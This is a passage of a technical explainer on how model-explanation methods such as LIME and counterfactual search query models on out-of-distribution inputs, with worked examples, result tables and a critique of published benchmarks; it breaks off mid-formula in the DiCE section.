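# How LIME, counterfactual search, permutation feature importance, activation maximization and integrated gradients query a model

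## What it means to query a model, and when a query is out of distribution

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), counterfactual search, permutation feature importance, activation maximization and integrated gradients are five widely used methods for explaining a trained machine-learning model. They return different things (respectively, a small linear formula, an altered input, a score, a picture and a list of numbers), but they work in much the same way. Each method constructs inputs, runs the model on them and condenses the results into something a person can inspect. Many of those inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, and much of the criticism of these methods stems from this mismatch.

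### The model as a function

To explain a trained model's outputs, it can be treated as a function f. The function takes a list of features x = (x1, ..., xd), such as a person's age and income or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as a price or the probability of a disease. Running the model does not change it. Anyone with access can run it as often as they like, on any list of values in the right format.

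A query is one input sent to a trained model to obtain its output or its gradient. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x1, ..., ∂f/∂xd, each giving the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) divides explanation by query into the four stages in its title. The analyst picks some rows of data, changes values in them, runs the model on the changed rows and combines the predictions into a summary. Intervention matters most here because it determines which inputs the model receives.

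A query need not describe anything that exists. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. Entering 71 in the age field of a child's record doesn't change the child's age, but the model now returns a prediction for age 71. Being able to enter any value makes querying attractive. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, note that questions about the model f are easier to answer than questions about the world, since f is on a computer and anyone can directly calculate the effect of changing an input.

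### Five methods and the access they need

A local explanation concerns one prediction. The explained input is the real input behind that prediction, such as a loan application that the bank's model turned down. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a critique of research on explainable AI (XAI), list the five methods together as ways of probing a model. In outline they work like this:

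- LIME samples inputs around the explained input, collects the model's outputs for them, fits a simple, usually linear, model called a surrogate to those outputs, and returns the surrogate's weights.
- Counterfactual search looks for an input close to the explained one that the model puts in a different, desired class, and returns that input.
- Permutation feature importance shuffles the values of one feature across the rows of a data set and returns the resulting loss of accuracy as the feature's score.
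- Activation maximization adjusts an input step by step, following the gradient, until a chosen unit of the network (a neuron, a channel, a direction or an output) responds as strongly as possible, and returns the finished input, which for an image model is a picture.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, for instance a black image, to the explained input, and returns an attribution, a list of numbers that divides the change in prediction among the features.

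LIME, counterfactual search and integrated gradients are local methods, and permutation feature importance is a global one. Activation maximization explains a unit of the network rather than an input.

The methods also differ in what the analyst needs access to. LIME needs only the model's outputs, and so do many versions of counterfactual search, although some use gradients to run faster. Anyone who can submit inputs to a web service and read its predictions can run the methods that need only outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this level of access black-box access. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a position paper that presents LIME as an example, defends the restriction to outputs on principle, because a method that doesn't use the model's internals keeps the explanation separate from the model.

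Permutation feature importance needs the model's outputs and labelled data, rows that include the right answer, because it measures how much the model's errors grow. Integrated gradients and activation maximization need gradients. For activation maximization, the analyst must also be able to read the activation of the chosen unit, which may lie deep inside the network. Gradients and activations come with what auditors call white-box access, which companies that sell predictions seldom give to outsiders.

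Freiesleben and König object to probing a model "in areas where it has not seen any data", not to probing as such.

### When a query is out of distribution

Scholbeck and colleagues make the usual assumption that each row of a model's training data is an independent draw from an unknown probability distribution, called the training distribution. This distribution assigns probability to whole combinations of values, so a query can be very unlikely under it even when each value is common on its own.

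If a table of people includes a girl of 7 who goes to school and a man of 71 who is retired, swapping their employment statuses produces a retired child of 7. No such person exists, but checking either column alone would not reveal this, because many people are 7 and many are retired. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children among the things that shuffled data may contain. Mase and colleagues give other examples, including people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling a data set that records both gender and pregnancy will have the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

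An out-of-distribution query falls in a region where the training distribution puts little probability, as with a retired 35-year-old, or none, as with the retired child. Some researchers use a stricter definition. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026), for example, deals only with inputs where the training density is exactly zero. Some algorithms judge whether a point is out of distribution, but according to Mase and colleagues there is no reliable way to find exactly where a distribution's support (the region with any probability at all) ends.

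Queries most often fall out of distribution because they combine feature values that can't occur together, but a single feature's value can also be enough. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, consider a feature with a few extreme outliers. If the analyst tries evenly spaced values of that feature, many of them fall in the gap between the outliers and the rest of the data. This happens even when the features are independent.

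A photograph of modest size has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and nearly every combination of them is noise. Many researchers therefore assume that high-dimensional data often lie on a surface of much lower dimension within the input space, which *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) states as a hypothesis. This surface is called the data manifold, and a point outside it is off-manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of pictures of faces, where coherent faces lie on the manifold and random points elsewhere give unrecognizable outputs. It also warns that people in machine learning often misuse the word "manifold". Nobody can write down the manifold of faces, and "off-manifold" usually means little more than "unlike any real picture".

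A model extrapolates when it returns an output for an input with no training data nearby. A rival definition uses only the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains every training point, and counts any input outside it as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiment in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the hull. By that definition, an ordinary new photograph that the model may classify easily counts as extrapolation, just as random noise does. The hull also contains unrealistic inputs, such as the average of two training photographs, which looks like a double exposure. An input's probability under the training distribution is a better guide for judging queries, although it can only be estimated.

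A model's output does not show whether the model is extrapolating. A neural network performs the same operation on inputs outside its training distribution as on inputs inside it, so it "answers with the same fluency" (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026). The explanation methods don't warn of extrapolation either. Molnar and colleagues remark that these methods can produce a seemingly meaningful description whether or not something is wrong.

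Freiesleben and König add that models with identical training data and similarly high test scores disagree in extrapolation regions. Their opinion paper contains no experiments and relies on earlier studies, some from the early 1990s, to show that models extrapolate poorly. Their reasoning does not depend on those studies. Test data normally come from the same distribution as training data, so a good test score is no evidence of how a model behaves outside that distribution.

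### Marginal and conditional sampling

A method that changes a feature has to take the new value from somewhere. Marginal sampling draws it without regard to the values of the other features. Conditional sampling draws it from those values that occur together with the other features' values. Write Xj for the feature in question and X−j for all the rest. For a row whose other values are x−j, the new value comes from

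- P(Xj) under marginal sampling,
- P(Xj | X−j = x−j) under conditional sampling.

If a fifth of the people in the table are retired, marginal sampling marks a 7-year-old as retired one time in five, while conditional sampling never does.

Shuffling a column is the form of marginal sampling that takes the least computation. The column keeps its own distribution but loses its connection with the target and every other feature, as *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper also describes an intermediate method, in which the analyst conditions only on a chosen set of features. This is marginal sampling when the set is empty and conditional sampling when it contains all the other features.

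The choice makes no difference when all features are independent of each other, but otherwise it can change the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states this for Shapley values, a family of attribution methods whose formula comes from game theory.

Conditional sampling is the much harder of the two because it requires estimating the conditional distribution from data. Burk and colleagues' software package offers several ways to do this. The simplest assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution; it is fast but handles only continuous features. Methods based on decision trees also handle categorical features such as employment status, but the most flexible of these takes more computing time. With any of these methods, errors in the estimate carry over into the explanation, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes.

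A method that samples conditionally may still make some out-of-distribution queries, though usually fewer and closer to the data. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two features, both uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Freely shuffling one feature scattered points far from the data. When they instead predicted that feature from the other and shuffled only the prediction errors, the new points were closer to the data, but some still fell outside the range in which data can occur. The points stayed within the data cloud only when they first converted both features to a normal scale, and their proof that this works covers only one form of dependence, the Gaussian copula.

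### The two-model example

A pair of models, invented for illustration, isolates the effect of such queries. There are two features. In every training row x2 equals x1, both are uniform on [0,1], and the target is x1. The models are

- Model A: A(x1, x2) = x1
- Model B: B(x1, x2) = x1 + max(0, |x1 − x2| − 0.1)

On a training row |x1 − x2| is zero, the extra term in B vanishes, and both models return x1, which is exactly right. The same holds for any test row from the same distribution, so no amount of ordinary testing can separate them. Only queries off the diagonal x1 = x2 can, and then only where the two features differ by more than 0.1:

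| Query (x1, x2) | Position | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | on the diagonal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.45) | off the diagonal, by less than 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | far off | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | far off | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Because of the 0.1 margin, the two models also have the same gradient at every training row (1 for x1 and 0 for x2), so methods that read gradients get no advantage over methods that read outputs. The gradients differ where x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.1, because B simplifies to x2 − 0.1 there and ignores x1. Any difference between an explanation of A and an explanation of B must therefore come from out-of-distribution queries, apart from chance variation in methods that sample at random.

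Both models resemble published examples. Janzing and colleagues use the function f(x1, x2) = x1 with two binary features that are always equal to show that conditional sampling can give credit to a feature the function ignores. Mase and colleagues use a function of three binary features that returns 1 for one combination and 0 for the other seven. In one version of their example, that combination is impossible, so the function is indistinguishable from a constant zero on any data that could occur.

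Only marginal sampling reveals the difference between models A and B. Suppose an analyst takes training rows and replaces x2. Under marginal sampling, the new x2 is uniform on [0,1] regardless of x1. The models differ when x2 is more than 0.1 away from x1, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Averaged over all queries, B's output is 0.243 higher than A's. Under conditional sampling, the new x2 always equals x1, so the analyst cannot tell the models apart. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should reflect a difference that no real row reveals. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a choice between explaining the model faithfully and explaining the data faithfully.

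## How LIME varies an input and fits a simple model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases LIME on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply near a particular input. The software generates samples differently for text, images and tables, but in all three cases most samples are far from the input being explained.

### The objective and the algorithm

A model's own features, such as the brightness of single pixels, are often hard for people to interpret. LIME therefore also describes the input being explained, x, as a list x′ of zeros and ones. Each entry shows whether something a person can recognize, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, is present. Every entry in x′ is 1. LIME also represents each sample as a list z′ of zeros and ones, from which it builds the input z that it sends to the model.

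The explanation is the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all samples. Each term is the squared gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by a weight πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance measure, and σ, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls as samples get farther from x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates and make the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, so an explanation lists at most K items.

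The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate samples by switching randomly chosen entries of x′ from 1 to 0 and building the corresponding inputs.
2. Run the model on each sample. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class.
3. Weight each sample by its proximity to the explained input.
4. Pick K entries with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and fit their weights by least squares.

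Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. In another test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The number of participants who trusted this model fell from 10 of 27 to 3 after they saw LIME's explanations.

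They also tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words for any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find what a model uses, but these models treat a text as an unordered bag of words. Removing words from a review therefore produces a less unusual input for them than for a model that processes whole sentences.

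### Samples for text and images

To vary a text with d distinct words, LIME picks a number from 1 to d, each equally likely, then chooses that many of the distinct words at random and removes every occurrence of them (*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, 2022). On average, a sample loses about half its distinct words. If a sentence has five words, all different, one sample in five is empty. When the model is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, LIME can replace the chosen words with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of deleting them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses this version.

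*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default code for images. The code divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It then switches each superpixel off with probability 1/2 by filling it with its own mean colour. (Ribeiro and colleagues' original paper has grey patches instead.) LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of the picture this way.

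If s of the d superpixels are off, the sample's weight is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)), with the kernel width ν = 0.25 by default.

LIME gives a sample a weight of 0.98 when a tenth of its superpixels are off, 0.50 when half are off, and 0.02 when nine tenths are off. It uses the same kind of distance and the same width for text. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the weight depends only on how many words are missing, so deleting "the" lowers the weight as much as deleting "not".

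The weights reduce the influence of the most damaged samples, but LIME generates hardly any lightly damaged pictures. One of Garreau and Mardaoui's examples has 72 superpixels. LIME turns off an average of 36 per sample, and a run of 1,000 samples will almost never include a picture with more than three quarters of its superpixels intact. LIME therefore fits the surrogate mostly to pictures with about half their superpixels turned off.

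The way LIME fills a patch also affects the explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a superpixel's weight could be near zero if its replacement looks much like the original, even when the model relies on that part of the picture. They also show that when parts matter only in combination, the linear surrogate gives each part less weight as the number of parts grows. In their artificial example, the model outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1 for a single superpixel and 1/8 for each of four.

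### Samples for tables

The table version generates samples in a less obvious way. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default code for continuous features:

1. Divide the range of each feature into four bins so that each holds a quarter of the data. The lowest bin starts at the smallest value in the data and the highest ends at the largest.
2. For each sample and each feature, pick one of the four bins with equal probability, independently of the other features.
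3. Draw a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin, with the mean and standard deviation of the data there.
4. Record a 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the explained input's value, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Run the model on 5,000 such samples, weight them and fit a linear surrogate to the zeros and ones.

The surrogate's weights then apply to statements such as "income is between 30,000 and 45,000". By default, the code fits these weights with ridge regression, which shrinks them all slightly towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg find that the result at the default setting is practically the same as ordinary least squares.

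The first three steps do not use the input being explained. For every row in the table, LIME draws samples from the same distribution, which runs from the minimum to the maximum of each feature. The explained input only affects which values count as 1 in step 4 and, through them, the weights. Two loan applicants who fall in the same bin on every feature therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model treats them differently.

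Each column of the sample looks much like the same column of the data, because each bin holds a quarter of the rows and LIME picks it a quarter of the time. But LIME draws each feature separately, so even if two features are highly correlated in the data, Garreau and von Luxburg write that "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". In a table of schoolchildren's ages and heights, one sample in sixteen would pair an age from the oldest quarter with a height from the shortest quarter.

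The weighting does not restore locality either. If a sample falls in a different bin from the explained input on m of the d features, its weight is exp(−m/(2ν²)). Garreau and von Luxburg report a default width of ν = √(0.75d), so the weight is exp(−m/(1.5d)). Whatever the number of features, a sample that differs on all of them still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, roughly half that of a sample that matches on all of them.

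Full matches are also rare. With two features, one sample in 16 falls in the same bins as the explained input. With ten features, about one in a million does, so a run of 5,000 samples will normally contain none.

### Whether a local method avoids extrapolation

LIME's default code for tables is local only in what it explains. It queries the model across the whole range of the data and on combinations of feature values that never occur. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a critique of methods that shuffle features, remarks that "Local explanation methods avoid extrapolation", but this is not true of LIME's default code for tables.

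The remark could hold for a version of LIME that gives weight only to samples close to the explained input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, study a variant in which the weight depends on the ordinary Euclidean distance between the sample and the explained input, so a narrow kernel makes distant samples irrelevant. But this variant still uses bins, and with a very narrow kernel every sample that counts falls in the same bins as the explained input. All the entries in z′ are then 1, and the surrogate reduces to a constant that explains nothing. A very wide kernel makes the surrogate describe the model's behaviour everywhere. Between these extremes, some widths reduce the surrogate's coefficient for an important feature to zero.

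A version of LIME that avoids long-range extrapolation needs a narrow kernel and no bins. Garreau and von Luxburg mention a package, iml, that meets part of this requirement by leaving out the binning. They also cite a result that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient methods, as one would expect from fitting a straight line to a very small region. LIME can't take such small steps on text and images as long as it works by removing whole words or superpixels.

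In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg call it "not so important" for the samples to follow the data, because the samples are there to explore the function around the explained input. They consider a Gaussian that imitates the data sufficient. In their main theorem, they prove that LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's partial derivatives. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't matter where the queries fall, but it does matter for a model whose slope changes outside the data.

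### The two-model example

Models A and B from the previous section show how much this can matter. Their two features are uniform on [0,1] and always equal in the data. B adds a term to A's output only where the features differ by more than 0.1.

Take (0.8, 0.8) as the input to explain. Both models return 0.8 there, and both feature values fall in the top bin, from 0.75 to 1. Suppose LIME draws uniformly within each bin, which is simpler than drawing from the truncated Gaussian. The samples are then spread evenly over the unit square, and the two features differ by more than 0.1 in 81% of them.

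Garreau and von Luxburg derive what LIME's weights converge to as the number of samples grows. When all samples count equally, the weight of feature j is

βj = p/(p − 1) · (E[f(x) | xj in the explained input's bin] − E[f(x)])

where p is the number of bins and E stands for the average over the samples. With four bins the factor in front is 4/3. The results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
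| Average output over all samples | 0.5 | 0.743 |
| Average when x1 is in the top bin | 0.875 | 1.180 |
| Average when x2 is in the top bin | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| Weight of x1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Weight of x2 | 0 | 0.08 |

In model B, x2 gets a positive weight because the extra term grows with the distance between x1 and x2, and a value of x2 near the end of the range is farther from x1, on average, than a value in the middle. LIME by default weights each sample 1, 0.72 or 0.51, depending on whether it differs from the input in no bin, one bin or both. With these sample weights, the weight of x2 in model B drops to about 0.04. A user would still see this effect, because random variation with 5,000 samples is only around 0.01.

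The explanation of B correctly describes the function over the whole square, because B does respond to x2 there. But it is misleading about how B arrives at its prediction for any row that could occur. A version of LIME without bins and with Euclidean weights of width 0.03 would put about 98% of the total weight on samples where the features differ by less than 0.1. It would give both models a slope close to 1 for x1 and close to 0 for x2.

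Keeping the bins and sampling only points that could occur also has a drawback. On the diagonal, x1 and x2 always fall in the same bin, so their columns of zeros and ones are identical and no regression can separate their effects. Ridge regression splits the credit evenly, giving each feature a weight of 0.25 in both models, although A ignores x2. Default LIME avoids this mistake. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that it gives a feature the model doesn't use a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, and the proof depends on drawing the features independently.

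### Other ways of sampling tables

Many researchers have tried to bring the samples closer to the data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 40 variants of LIME and sorts them by the step they change. Among those that change the sampling, GMM-LIME fits a mixture of Gaussians to the data and samples from it, which preserves correlations that the default code loses. DLIME clusters the training data and takes the nearest neighbours of the explained input. ALIME and MeLIME use autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, to help generate samples.

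It is hard to tell which of these variants works best, because Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of them, and many of the papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. There is more evidence for images and text, where several groups have measured how realistic the samples are or compared the resulting explanations.

### Filling image patches with an inpainter

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) put an inpainter called DeepFill into LIME without changing the rest of the algorithm. They named the result LIME-G.

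They gave a classifier a photograph of a freight car, and it assigned the correct class a probability of 0.832. When LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. They then collected 100,000 of LIME's samples from 200 photographs. The classifier could choose among 1,000 classes, but it assigned about 20.5% of the samples to just three: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. With LIME-G, the predicted classes were spread almost evenly. LIME therefore fits its surrogate in large part to the model's reaction to grey patches.

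Better samples improved the explanations only modestly. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen compared the region each explanation highlighted with a box that people had drawn around the object. The error rate was 28.05% for LIME and 26.55% for LIME-G. An explanation scores well on this test if it highlights the object, whether or not the model used that region. An accurate explanation of the wolf classifier would highlight the snow and score badly.

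A second test deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and records how the class probability falls. Lower scores are better, and LIME-G scored 0.117 against LIME's 0.136. This is the stronger of the two results because the test replaces pixels with a constant value, much as LIME does, and so might have been expected to favour LIME. The two methods were about equal on a third measure, the saliency metric, which checks whether the classifier still recognizes the object in a crop of the highlighted region.

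Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, measured directly how far the altered pictures were from real ones. Their measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by what they produce inside a trained network. The analyst runs both sets through the InceptionV3 classifier and records 2,048 activations near its output for every image. A Gaussian fitted to each set of activations has a mean (μ for real images, μg for altered ones) and a covariance matrix (Σ and Σg), and the distance is

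FID = ‖μ − μg‖² + trace(Σ + Σg − 2(ΣΣg)^½)

It is zero when the two Gaussians are identical. Lindl and colleagues used 10,000 real photographs and five altered versions of each, with these results:

| Filling for the switched-off superpixels | FID |
|---|---|
| Mean colour (LIME) | 30.5 |
| DeepFill, an older inpainter (LIME-G) | 56.5 |
| LaMa, a newer inpainter (LILI) | 6.7 |

LILI is their own method. The older inpainter produced pictures that were farther from real photographs than flat patches of colour did, so using a generative model does not by itself bring the queries into the training distribution. LIME requires an inpainter to fill about half the picture at once, in scattered pieces, which is harder than removing a single object.

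A low FID can also mean that the inpainter is restoring what it should remove. An inpainter that restored every picture exactly would score zero. Lindl and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with a photograph of rose hips, where the superpixels didn't quite cover the fruit and LaMa rebuilt it from the bits left at the edges. They added an option to enlarge each hole by a few pixels. With a suitable margin, the fruit disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

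On 100 photographs, LILI with a three-pixel margin averaged −1.82 on the saliency metric, where lower is better, and LIME averaged −1.63. In a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, but LIME did not with any of eight simple fillings, including the mean colour of the neighbouring patches.

LIME gave more consistent explanations. Lindl and colleagues repeated each explanation ten times and measured the agreement between the rankings, where 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more stable than LIME, but they used a different measure of agreement and a version of LIME that fills patches with grey instead of their mean colour, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that realistic samples lead to stable explanations. One likely reason for the instability is that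 an inpainter fills the same hole differently depending on which other holes are open, whereas the mean colour of a patch never changes.

### Changing the whole picture

Inpainting still works one superpixel at a time. If a classifier judges hair colour, LIME will almost never remove all the hair in one sample, because the hair covers many superpixels and each has an even chance of being switched off. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) replaces this switching with a generative model that produces realistic variations of the whole picture, so that related features change together. The paper tests two types of generative model: a normalizing flow, which converts pictures into random-looking codes and back without loss, and a diffusion model, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it in a slightly different way. Since every superpixel changes to some degree, POMELO scores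 each one by its similarity to the original instead of marking it zero or one.

They tested it on a network that classified hair colour in portraits of celebrities. To judge realism they used the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the centre of the training images' activations, taking their spread into account. Higher scores mean less typical images:

| Images | Score |
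|---|---|
| Flow model | 398 |
| Real photographs not used in training | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainting | 418 |
| Mean colour | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| Photographs from an unrelated data set | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |

Portraits with blacked-out patches were less typical of portraits than photographs of entirely different things were. The black patches also pushed the classifier towards one answer, black hair. Portraits with patches filled with the default mean colour were almost as typical as the real photographs. These portraits measured only 64 by 64 pixels, with about 65 superpixels, so filling a patch with its own mean colour hardly changed the picture. The samples stayed realistic but varied little, which gave the surrogate less to learn from. Whether default LIME makes out-of-distribution queries therefore depends on the size of the pictures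 and patches as well as on the filling.

POMELO's explanations overlapped more than LIME's did with hair regions that people had outlined. Ademi and colleagues also ran tests that delete or insert pixels according to the explanation's ranking. They drew no firm conclusions from these tests because each method tended to do best when the test filled deleted pixels the same way the method did. For example, explanations built on black patches were good at predicting the effect of black patches. Tests of this kind cannot show which filling is right.

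Ademi and colleagues say openly that their method, POMELO, explains the model and the data distribution together. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, POMELO would always change hair and eyes together and would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. This is the same outcome as the 0.25 for x2 in model A. They regard it as useful for discovering accidental correlations in the data, and it may be, but a user who wants to know what the classifier itself responds to would get the wrong answer.

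### Filling gaps in text with a language model

Deleting words can turn a sentence into nonsense, but a large language model can fill the gaps. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) keep some words of the sentence and have Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the rest. They instruct it to preserve the classifier's original label in half of the samples and to push the sentence towards a different label in the other half. Each explanation uses only 20 samples. An earlier method, LLiMe, has a language model paraphrase the whole sentence, which may change wording, grammar and tone at once and make it hard to attribute a change in the classifier's output to any one word.

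They tested these methods on 150 correctly classified sentences, 50 from each of three data sets: SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment), HateXplain (hateful or offensive language) and CoLA (sentences with grammatical errors). They scored the methods by ROC-AUC, roughly the probability that an explanation ranks a word that human annotators marked as important above one they did not mark. Random ranking gives 0.5.

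| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34%, 87% and 135%. The largest gain is on CoLA, where LIME scored only 0.255. An uninformative method would score about 0.5, so LIME consistently ranked the words that people marked below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's failure to broken sentences that carry no signal, but a lack of signal should produce scores near 0.5. A consistent reversal looks more like a sign problem, which could arise if words that count against the predicted class end up at the bottom of the ranking. The 135% gain is therefore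 a poor measure of what fluent samples contribute, and LIME-LLM's lead of about 0.1 over chance on CoLA is more informative.

LLiMe scored below chance on all three data sets. It also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain sentences, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked paraphrases of abuse.

The score measures agreement with people about which words justify the label, so even a high score would not show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier. A classifier can reach the right label using other words, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting". LIME-LLM also preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and Mihaila and colleagues refined its instructions on examples with marked words. Some of the agreement with human annotators may therefore come from the language model's own estimate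 of which words matter. The choice of language model does affect the score, which fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude and the classifier stayed the same.

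## How counterfactual search finds a nearby input with another output

Counterfactual search runs the model many times, as LIME does, but it returns a single input instead of a formula that summarizes many outputs. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's model that rejects a woman's loan application. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would have accepted her if her salary were 5,000 euros higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. This is true of the model whether or not such an applicant could exist.

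### The objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard version of the method. Write x for the explained input, c for a candidate counterfactual and t for the desired output. The search looks for the c that minimizes

λ · (f(c) − t)² + d(x, c), where d(x, c) = Σ |xk − ck| / MADk

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the second measures how far the candidate is from the explained input. The sum runs over the features k. MADk is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between the feature's values and their median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size add less to the distance if the feature varies a lot in the data. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the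 explanation short.

The weight λ has to rise during the search. Suppose a model returns its first feature unchanged, that feature is 0.4 in the explained input, and the target output is 0.6. With the plain distance |x1 − c1|, the minimum lies at 0.6 − 1/(2λ). The output is 0.55 when λ is 10 and 0.595 when λ is 100, but below λ = 2.5 the search stays at the explained input. Wachter and colleagues therefore minimize, increase λ and minimize again until the output is close enough to the target. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the same objective but puts λ in front of the distance, where raising it would have the opposite effect.

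The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With an ordinary squared distance, the search gave race, which the data code as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned GPAs of 8.4 and −1.6. Exam scores cover a much wider range than GPAs, so an unscaled distance treats even an absurd change in GPA as small. With the scaled distance above, the GPAs did not change and the exam scores moved to between 32 and 36. For both black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

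### Many queries, one answer

The search may send the model thousands of inputs to find the one shown to the person who receives the explanation. Because the objective can have several local minima, Wachter and colleagues start each run from random feature values and keep the best result. A random combination of values is usually out of distribution, and so are many of the points between it and the final answer.

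A counterfactual search discards the outputs it collects on the way, and its final claim about the model depends on one query. The earlier queries only affect which counterfactual the search finds. They can still misdirect it, for example if the gradients in an empty region point towards a poor local minimum, but they can't make the final claim false. They therefore do less harm than LIME's samples, which all influence the surrogate's weights.

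### Three ways to search

Gradient descent changes all the features a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the objective. Wachter and colleagues do this for one counterfactual. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) present in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, does it for several at once. For k counterfactuals c1, ..., ck, it minimizes

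average of loss(f(ci), t) + λ1 · average of d(x, ci) − λ2 · det(K)

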